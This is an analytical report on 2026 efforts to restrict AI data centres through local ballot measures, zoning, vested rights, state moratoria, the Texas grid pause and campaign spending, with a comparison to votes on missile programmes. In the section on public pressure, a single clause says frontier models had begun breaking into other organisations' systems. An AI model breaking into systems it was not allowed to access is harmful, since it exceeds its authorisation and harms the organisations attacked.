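The council has the widest discretion. It can reject a rezoning simply because residents dislike the project, whereas state agencies must apply written criteria. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so a grid connection is more often late than refused.

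The utility commission mostly decides who pays for a data centre's power supply. If a utility builds power stations for a 1.3-gigawatt data centre that leaves after five years, the utility's other customers may have to cover the remaining cost, unless the commission has made the data centre sign a long contract. Wisconsin law, unusually, treats an application for a large power station or high-voltage line as approved if the commission doesn't rule within 180 days of a complete application, or 360 if its chair extends the deadline.

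Residents who opposed the Port Washington campus held none of these powers, so they petitioned for a public vote. In April 2026, 66 per cent of voters approved a rule requiring the city to get voters' consent before offering developers large tax incentives. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), business groups had sued over the referendum, and city officials largely agreed with them but said they had to hold it. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court might still invalidate the result. The rule concerned future incentives, and the campus already had its agreement.

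### The votes of 3 November 2026

Many more towns voted on data centres on 3 November, when local measures were on the ballot in ten states. Restrictions won almost everywhere, but published counts of the measures differ. National Law Review (2026) counted 41. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 45, citing a website that tracked the votes, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported a consultancy's later tally that also adds up to 45. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cited the Ohio Capital Journal's total of 47. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, also gave 47, citing Ballotpedia, but for a different period.

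| Source | Total | What it covers | For restriction | Against | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | 41 | 3 November, after all the counts | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Engadget | 45 | 3 November, as of the next morning | 39, of which 6 projected | 1 | 5 |
| FOX 2 Detroit | 45 | 3 November, later tally | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| WOWO | 47 | 3 November, with two counts unfinished | 44 | 1 | 2 |
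| Chen | 47 | Votes decided in all of 2026, as of 4 November | 46 | 1 | At least 3 |

The later count of 45 and the Ohio Capital Journal's 47 agree on the settled results and differ only by two measures whose votes were still being counted. The lower figure of 41 may come partly from grouping. Wilmington, Ohio, held four votes on separate parcels, and treating them as one reduces 45 to 42, which leaves one measure unaccounted for. Wilmington's four votes would also explain why some sources list 21 Ohio measures when only 18 communities voted. Ballotpedia's 47 includes votes from earlier in the year, such as Port Washington's, so its November total must be lower.

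Accounts also differ on what the measures did. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, but two accounts describe the measures too broadly. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, call all 47 of them moratoriums. Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities, wrote that every place except Harwood, North Dakota, had banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says in its headline that all ten states voted for bans, but its text identifies only "at least six" localities that did.

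| Kind of measure | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Urbana, Hubbard, Piqua and Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Building in another town |
| Ban above a threshold | A ten-year ban in Kansas on centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Designs that use less water |
| Temporary moratorium | Often 180 days | Building after it expires, under whatever rules the town has written by then |
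| Size cap | Usually 25 megawatts | Smaller data centres |
| Voter consent | In Janesville, Wisconsin, for projects over $450 million on a former General Motors site | Winning a local vote |
| Compulsory hearings | Harwood, where voters rejected the idea | Approval by the council after a hearing |

Wilmington fits none of these rows because its voters rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres, which left the existing rules in force. Piqua's voters approved a ban and also recalled three city commissioners who had supported a Meta data centre.

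Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in all, 77 per cent of them for restriction. The average was fewer than 6,000 votes per measure, but a town that small has the same power over a site as a large city would.

A cap of 25 megawatts rules out a leading AI training campus but still allows many ordinary data centres, including some that run finished models for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. A company would need 38 sites at the cap to match it. Developers can spread a training run across several sites, but linking 38 of them would be slow and expensive.

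Voters seem to have chosen the number for other reasons, chiefly worries about the grid and household bills. According to National Law Review, the number roughly separates what people think of as a normal data centre from the giant ones, and critics find it arbitrary. It is near the bottom of the 20-to-100-megawatt range that state laws use to define a large electricity user, according to NCSL (2026), the national association of state legislatures.

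Nine of the Ohio communities copied their cap from a proposed state constitutional amendment. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that the amendment's sponsor, Conserve Ohio, has moved the proposal to the 2027 ballot. A statewide cap would be a much stronger constraint than the local ones, because a company couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county.

### Vested rights

Most of these measures came too late to affect projects that were already fully approved. A vested right entitles a developer to complete a project under the rules that applied at an earlier date. State law sets that date, which varies widely between states.

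In Ohio, a 1960 state supreme court decision protects owners from later zoning changes once they have applied for a building permit that the zoning then in force allows. California protects them only after they have received a permit and done substantial work in reliance on it. Suppose a developer applies in March, gets its permit in July and plans to pour foundations in October. If voters approve a ban in August, the developer can probably continue in Ohio but not in California.

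This helps explain what happened in Monterey Park, California, where 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres in June 2026. According to CP&amp;DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026), the ban applied to at least one project that was almost ready to build. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that only another public vote can lift it. Developers in such states can protect themselves earlier with a development agreement, a contract in which the city promises not to change the rules that apply to a project.

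Developers gain vested rights as a project advances, so secrecy helps them legally. In the Tucson area of Arizona, county officials negotiated for over a year about an Amazon data centre under an agreement that barred them from naming the company. Ruddock (2025) reports in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* that residents learned of the plan only weeks before the meeting at which the county rezoned the land.

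In Harwood, a town of roughly 800 people, Applied Digital began building a data centre less than a month after residents heard about the project in September 2025. More than a year later, residents voted on whether to require hearings for large industrial projects, and about three-quarters said no. In *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*, Thornton and Ford quote a councillor who feared that a yes vote would lead Applied Digital to take its site out of the city, which would then lose the tax revenue.

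On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld their council's support for a $6.6 billion data centre. The council had unanimously approved up to $55 billion in bonds, which the company repays rather than the city, and a 65 per cent cut in property tax for 30 years. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, but about 65 per cent of the roughly 1,000 voters backed the council. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that the builder, Serverfarm, had given $150,000 to local schools, which one of the organisers thought had won people over. Serverfarm had started work months before the vote, so a defeat would have made the project more expensive without necessarily ending it.

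Both towns that voted for the industry already had a data centre under construction and a local government that supported it. Two small towns are limited evidence, but it seems likely that voters are more willing to support a general restriction than to lose a particular taxpayer. Another vote, on whether to prohibit data centres, was due in North Dakota on 15 December.

### State moratoria

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on data centres, in April 2026. It would have stopped those of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

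On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order imposing a one-year moratorium on data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state's environmental department will not issue discretionary permits unless the application was already complete, which protects the projects furthest along. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) adds that another department must hold applications until it finishes a study of environmental effects. The legislature had passed its own bill with a lower threshold, 20 megawatts, but had not yet sent it to her. An order is easier to reverse than a statute, and Hochul's office said the ban would end once the state had written its new standards.

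McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania made local consent a precondition for state permits. By November, Oregon had paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. After the election, Conserve Ohio asked Ohio's outgoing legislature for a 12-month moratorium. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor of Texas in January 2027, has called for an immediate moratorium in Texas.

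### The Texas grid pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid run by ERCOT, which serves most of the state. The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large electricity users and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott also halted state environmental permits for data centres.

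According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the state's environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. A late-November story that Texas had lifted its freeze was therefore only half right. A developer could get permission to build a data centre but not to connect it to the grid. ERCOT had to file its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them on 17 December.

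Requests to connect to the Texas grid came to 474 gigawatts in August, against a record peak demand of a little over 90 (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Many were speculative. In September ERCOT, the grid operator, provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the study. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

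Leaving the queue also costs money. To be included in the study, most large users had to provide security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus. Under the draft rules in force when the pause began, a developer that withdrew would have had to pay the utility's costs and could then have recovered only 20 per cent of the remaining security, which is at most $10 million for a campus of that size.

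According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the pause probably does not cover projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's area or projects that make all their own power and never connect to the grid. Another law firm's note, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without an ERCOT connection.

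### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely cited figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) repeats Data Center Watch's count for April to June from Bloomberg. The article describes these projects as "blocked or delayed", although its headline mentions only blocked projects.

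The group's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, gave figures of $18 billion for blocked projects and $46 billion for delayed ones over two years, so blocked projects made up only 28 per cent of the total. The free summary for early 2026 combines the two categories in a single total, defines neither and leaves the data on individual projects to a paid edition. A project delayed by three months counts the same in such a total as one that permanently lost its site.

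The dollar values are also uncertain. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for 2025 but includes only projects with a publicly disclosed value, so the total could be higher. But an announced value is what a company said it would spend, often over many years, and a blocked project may reappear elsewhere. McGuireWoods attached $64 billion to the local bans and restrictions enacted by August 2026, but that figure comes from Data Center Watch's first report, which covered an earlier period.

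Other trackers found few cancellations. The research firm Sightline Climate had recorded only nine by February 2026, though more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline expected trouble for 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects due in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and opposition among the causes. A council's moratorium does little harm to a developer who would have to wait two years for transformers anyway.

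*August 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes, 2026) put American data centre construction starts at $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Part of the increase reflects higher building costs. Construction starts some time after consent, so the November votes would affect these figures only in 2027 or later.

### A grid limit in Ireland and a planning challenge in Britain

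In Ireland, a shortage of grid capacity has restricted new data centres without a vote by parliament or the electorate. Data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. By then the grid operator, EirGrid, had stopped offering new connections around Dublin and didn't expect to resume until about 2028.

Ireland's energy regulator replaced the informal halt on new data centres with conditions in December 2025. A new data centre must have generators or batteries, on its site or nearby, that can match its demand. After a transition period, it must also cover 80 per cent of its yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. A 100-megawatt centre running at full capacity uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so its owner would need about 700 gigawatt-hours from new wind or solar farms. The conditions apply throughout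 Ireland. They have probably had little effect on new models, because Ireland mostly hosts cloud services rather than frontier training.

In Britain, a local council refused permission for a 90-megawatt data centre near Iver in Buckinghamshire. The site was an old landfill in the green belt, the protected land around London. The developer appealed, and in July 2025 the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, overruled the council. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, then asked the High Court to cancel her decision because the government had not required a full environmental assessment.

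The government conceded in January 2026 that it had made an error and that the court should quash the permission. Quashing sends an application back to the minister, who can approve it again after correcting the mistake, so the campaigners had delayed the project without gaining the power to block it. Since early 2026, developers have also been able to ask a minister to treat a large data centre as nationally significant infrastructure, which takes the decision away from the council.

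### Overriding a refusal or going elsewhere

The American federal government has no equivalent power over private land, and the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would have left zoning to the states. In July 2025, however, Trump ordered agencies to offer federal land for data centres and speed up their permits. The Energy Department chose four sites, including parts of the nuclear complexes at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.

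The largest such plan is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. According to DC Radar's unofficial list, *Every data center we're tracking*, SoftBank broke ground there in March 2026 on a 10-gigawatt campus with 9.2 gigawatts of gas power, in partnership with the Energy Department and the utility AEP Ohio. The project is more than ten times the size of Colossus 2. Ohio is also the state whose towns voted most often for caps.

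A town's zoning code generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but state law can still apply to private tenants there. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest. A data centre on federal land may also need state air permits, and if it draws on the grid, a state commission still oversees the utility that supplies it.

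On-site power lets a developer start without waiting for a grid connection. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but many of its gas turbines are across the state line in Mississippi. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 of them had no permits. If so, xAI used these turbines without the consent that is meant to come first, and regulators had to act afterwards. Data centres with on-site power still need zoning approval. In Upper Sandusky, a company planned a 150-megawatt gas plant to supply a neighbouring data centre directly, but the city's ban left it without a customer next door.

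States can override local governments on zoning because local zoning powers come from state law. They can also give local governments a veto, as Pennsylvania did.

Often a developer doesn't need an override, because it can go elsewhere. Applied Digital considered the city of Fargo before it chose Harwood. Near Tucson, a developer kept its site even though the city council refused in August 2025 to annex the land, which would have brought it city water. The company stayed under county jurisdiction and redesigned the project to use air cooling, so the refusal saved water but didn't prevent the data centre. State regulators approved its power contract that December. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes an executive who expects developers to move between states in the same way, and an industry advocate who thinks some projects could go abroad.

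Far more places would have to refuse data centres before developers ran out of sites. ERCOT's top tier alone equals about 70 data centres the size of Colossus 2. If nine-tenths of that capacity were never built, the rest would still equal about seven in a single state. A region-wide grid limit is harder to avoid than a town's ban, because every site in the region depends on the same lines and power stations. But even in Texas, a developer can build outside ERCOT's area or bring its own turbines.

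Refusals cause delays, which matter to a company whose chips are losing value. They also make already approved sites more valuable as new ones get harder to open, according to early market commentary cited by National Law Review. That would help the developers with the most existing computing power and hurt smaller rivals that still need to build.

Developers use data centres both to train models and to serve customers. Local rules rarely distinguish between the two, so a developer short of sites can usually choose which to cut. A company with less electricity than it planned for could raise prices or limit customers' usage, and keep its largest campus for the next training run. Restrictions meant to slow AI could therefore reduce public access to existing models before they reduced the training of new ones.

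## Public opinion, elections and campaign money

Some towns voted directly on data centres in November 2026, but the public rarely has that kind of power over AI. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans cannot vote nationally on whether a company may train or release a model. About half of the states let citizens put a law to a popular vote, including California, where voters could in principle write rules for frontier developers. Otherwise the public has to work through officials. Voters can remove officials at elections, and the threat of removal can make officials change course beforehand. Organised groups can make that threat more credible.

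Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". Six weeks before he faced re-election in 2026, he halted state permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits afterwards. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only". If Abbott acted out of fear of defeat, that fear changed policy before anyone had voted, but the pause was incomplete and he lost to Hinojosa. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas, thought fear of defeat explained the change but had not seen Abbott's internal polling.

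By August, candidates in both parties were, like Abbott, distancing themselves from data centre projects that their own leaders had courted for years, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In New Jersey, the Republican congressman Jeff Van Drew backed an AI data centre in his district and later withdrew his support. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* links his defeat to the project. The project may well have contributed, but Republicans lost ground across the country in that election, so testing this would require comparing his result with those of Republicans in similar districts that had no data centre.

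### What people say they want

Political scientists distinguish what people say they want (preference) from how much an issue counts when they vote (salience). Most AI surveys measure preference.

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, polled American adults on the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The poll shows that concern is widespread, but it does not measure what people would give up because of it, since respondents could rate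 everything as important and most rated economic growth highly too.

A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found a similar tension. People wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). Those wishes conflict unless China also slows down. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters had asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

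Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to its *AI Topline*, 65 per cent said "too little", as did 53 per cent of Republicans, and 8 per cent said "too much". Even among the small group of 84 people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 per cent said "too little". The question did not specify the kind of regulation, so someone who wants a law against deepfakes and someone who wants a ban on superintelligence would give the same answer.

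British opinion looks similar. In March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents. It found that 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, and 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That power resembles a halt order, but the survey mostly concerned everyday uses of AI, such as facial recognition and assessments for welfare benefits.

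Public opinion on data centres has changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which Americans were evenly split, with 44 per cent in support. By August 2026, 71 per cent opposed AI data centres in their own area, according to a Gallup poll cited in an opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). Some of the difference may come from the questions, since people often accept a type of building in general but not near their home.

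### What decides their vote

Polls taken around the midterms give very different impressions of how much AI mattered.

| What voters were asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | NBC exit poll | 76% would |
| Were data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | NBC exit poll | 56% said yes |
| Were they a crucial factor? | NBC exit poll | 23% said yes |
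| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, a Republican firm | 1% said AI |

NBC's 56 per cent and Cygnal's 1 per cent are compatible. NBC's respondents could call any number of issues major, while Cygnal's question seems to have allowed only one answer. About nine in ten voters told CBS News that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so data centres came well behind both. CNN asked voters to choose the nation's top issue from a list of six that did not include AI, so voters who cared most about AI could not say so. American broadcasters have long pooled their exit polling, so similar figures from NBC, CBS and CNN may not be independent.

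News reports differ on what NBC's question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, whereas Engadget mentions "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter can strongly oppose data centres without caring about the AI they run.

One per cent of voters can still decide a close election, because the margin changes by two points if they switch from one candidate to the other. Van Drew lost by three points, so 1.5 per cent of voters switching would account for his whole losing margin. But voters who care most about AI don't affect the result if they would have supported the same party anyway. A worried politician needs to know how many people would switch, and none of these questions measures that.

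The closest evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link between opposition and voting intention remained after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. Causation could still run the other way, if people who had already turned against Republicans adopted the Democrats' position on data centres.

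### Electricity bills or frontier models

The same researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Environmental harm was cited by 28 per cent, quality of life by 15 per cent and utility costs by 10 per cent, while only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. If each answer fell into one category, these three local concerns together outnumbered distrust of AI by about four to one, and some of that distrust was presumably about jobs or privacy rather than dangerous models.

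CNN's data show a similar pattern. According to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, 88 per cent of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate would oppose a data centre in their community, while 65 per cent thought AI would mostly hurt society. So at least 23 per cent of these voters would oppose a local data centre but did not think AI would mostly hurt society.

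Attitudes to AI and to local data centres are related, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. In focus groups held by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, people called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. People who dislike AI may find it easier to complain about water, so the reasons they give for opposing data centres could understate how much AI itself matters.

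Many Americans worry about frontier models. Most respondents to the CBS/YouGov survey feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use models to harm others. These figures don't show how much of the anger voters expressed in elections came from that fear. A survey experiment could give a better estimate. Researchers would describe the same proposed data centre to everyone, with the same noise, jobs and effect on bills, but tell a random half that it would train new frontier models and the other half that it would store hospital records. The difference in opposition between the two groups would be a fair measure of concern about the models.

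If voters care mostly about their electricity bills, a politician can satisfy them by making data centres pay for their own power, without restricting the development of frontier models.

### Who spent what in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws, and its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, a Scripps News report based on federal filings, found that Public First's affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The table's figures come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit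 published as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

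Meta separately announced $65 million for two funds aimed at state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million, more than the two AI networks combined.

Some of the candidates who received this support have since shaped the federal bills. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, and Public First backed Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53.

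Leading the Future's advertisements were often about subjects such as immigration and the economy, with no mention of AI, a method crypto donors had used in 2024. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertising owes the group a favour, but the voters have not endorsed lighter regulation.

### Why the results don't measure the money

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June, although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. The result doesn't show how much either side's spending mattered. Bores might have lost by more without Public First's money, and he might have lost even if Leading the Future hadn't spent $8 million against him. Public First may also have spent so much because he was in trouble.

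Win rates are also a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent, but many of Leading the Future's were in safe seats. Some were already front-runners when the group stepped in. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* said this of Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. If, without the group's spending, 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would have won on average. A network that spends its money on close contests will look less successful even if the money has more effect there.

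Field experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), analysed 49 of them and estimated that the average effect of contact on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Money can influence voters more in primaries, where they can't simply follow their party. Leading the Future seems to have reached the same conclusion, as it spent $27.4 million on primaries, about half its total, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Its candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, lost the general election despite more than $4 million in support.

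Donors may also care more about how winners behave than about who wins. The evidence on whether spending influences that behaviour is mixed so far. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, came out for state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main Democratic beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". But a legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any filing. Leading the Future also needs fewer allied legislators than Public First does, because its donors mostly want to stop or weaken laws.

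### Employees and the freeze campaign

Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which funded the attack on Bores. He planned to give the same again but backed out after the primary amid protests from OpenAI's employees. Frontier developers depend on a small number of specialists who could easily work elsewhere, so staff have some leverage that voters lack. In this case they used it to influence an executive's political donation, which is much easier to give up than a training run.

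A group called Irreplaceable is trying to turn diffuse anger into a national movement. In the week of 30 November, it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP. The group wants to halt all frontier AI development to give Congress time to write good laws. Most respondents to the CBS/YouGov survey would not go that far.

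Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts from anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children's use of AI. The group intends to build a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in 2028 and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. For the strategy to work, people who joined because of their electricity bills must stay and demand limits on catastrophic risk. Even if it works, developers would have three more years without those rules.

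Protos' hostile report *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* says the group pays organisers $2,000 a week, does not disclose its donors and has ties to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. Paid organisers are normal in large campaigns. The undisclosed donors are a better reason for caution, because politicians will want to know whether they face a popular movement or a well-funded organisation.

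The nuclear freeze campaign grew out of a 1980 proposal by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which calls for a similar movement against AI, reports that 59 per cent of voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed a freeze that year. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls found support of 70 per cent or more, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

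Public concern about nuclear war was much less stable than support for a nuclear freeze. In December 1983, 24 per cent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was the country's most important problem, nearly four times as many as in July. ABC had just broadcast *The Day After*, a film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Eleven months later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it.

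There was never a formal freeze, but The Nation's article argues that the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control, and Reagan's diary records that the film left him "greatly depressed". The movement's influence is hard to separate from Mikhail Gorbachev's own reasons for wanting smaller arsenals. Randy Kehler, one of the organisers, later regretted allying with politicians who had adopted the freeze only to express their dissatisfaction with Reagan, because this turned a bipartisan cause into a Democratic one. Opponents of data centres, who have just helped Democrats win, could make the same mistake.

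### Majority support and no federal law

Annenberg found majority support for more regulation, but Congress had still passed no law on frontier developers by early December, so any informal veto the public may have did not work in this case.

Public opinion has had less effect on AI developers than on data centres, partly because the default already favoured developers. The majority who wanted restrictions had to get a law passed, which a veto could not do. Officials who fear a public backlash can stop a data centre by refusing to approve it.

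The majority also did not agree on a remedy. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26 per cent said state governments and 24 per cent said Congress. Legislators who want to respond to the public can therefore justify supporting, opposing or rewriting almost any bill.

Even when the public agrees on a remedy, legislators may not adopt it. In April 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on expanding background checks for gun buyers. Polls showed that more than 80 per cent of Americans were in favour. The proposal got 54 votes and needed 60. Many of the senators who opposed it came from states where gun owners were better organised than supporters of the checks and more likely to base their vote on the issue.

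Some officials also have more reason than others to fear defeat. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI in the September AP-NORC poll, but he cannot run for president again. Senators who won full terms in November are not up for reelection until 2032.

American procedure cannot be the whole explanation, however. Britain's government has the votes to pass a frontier AI law, and the 2025 survey suggests that the public would approve, but ministers have not proposed one. They have had no reason to fear that waiting would lose them votes, which suggests that low salience can keep the status quo in place even where there are few veto points.

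It is also too early to say that public pressure has failed in the United States. The November 2026 election gave voters their first chance to replace members of Congress since frontier models began breaking into other organisations' systems, and the winners do not take office until January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, voters appear to have given the winners a mandate to address AI policy. The whole House faces voters again in November 2028, but members who won by opposing data centres may think a law on electricity bills will be enough to get them re-elected.

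## Comparison with controls on weapons programmes

When a democracy builds a missile or a nuclear warhead, the state owns the weapon or is its only domestic buyer, and taxpayers pay for it. In the United States, the programme ends unless Congress votes it more money, normally every year. Private investors pay for frontier AI training, so it can continue unless legislators act to stop it.

Weapons programmes face fewer checks from outside the national government than frontier AI developers do. Secrecy leaves fewer people able to object, and *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006) describes the courts' role in nuclear matters as almost non-existent. For example, opponents of a Navy weapons store in Hawaii wanted a public study of what would happen if it held nuclear warheads. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the Navy did not have to publish one, because the location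 of its warheads was secret. Frontier AI developers have faced lawsuits from authors, new state laws and refusals by small towns.

### Annual votes on Safeguard

Yearly votes give opponents repeated chances to end a programme. If a programme had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each vote, and the votes were independent, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Real votes are not independent, because a programme gains supporters once it has created jobs and spent billions.

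The hardest-fought of these votes was over Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors that Richard Nixon proposed in 1969 to shoot down incoming missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it 10 to 7. Canada's ambassador reported that the losing side would file a minority report, which most commentators could not remember happening before with a major defence system (University of Toronto Library's *30 June 1969*). He thought the full Senate might split 51 to 49.

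On 6 August 1969, Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, proposed banning all work on the Safeguard anti-missile system, including research, and lost 11 to 89. According to Time's *Nation*, other opponents of Safeguard then persuaded her to offer a version that allowed research on different anti-missile systems. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, part of an academic database of roll calls, records the vote on this version as a 50–50 tie. The table shows this vote and five other attempts to limit anti-missile spending.

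| Date | What the amendment would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1968 | Barred spending on an anti-missile system until July 1969 | 34 | 52 |
| October 1968 | Barred deployment of Sentinel, Safeguard's predecessor, for the rest of the budget year | 25 | 45 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stopped Safeguard but allowed research on other systems | 50 | 50 |
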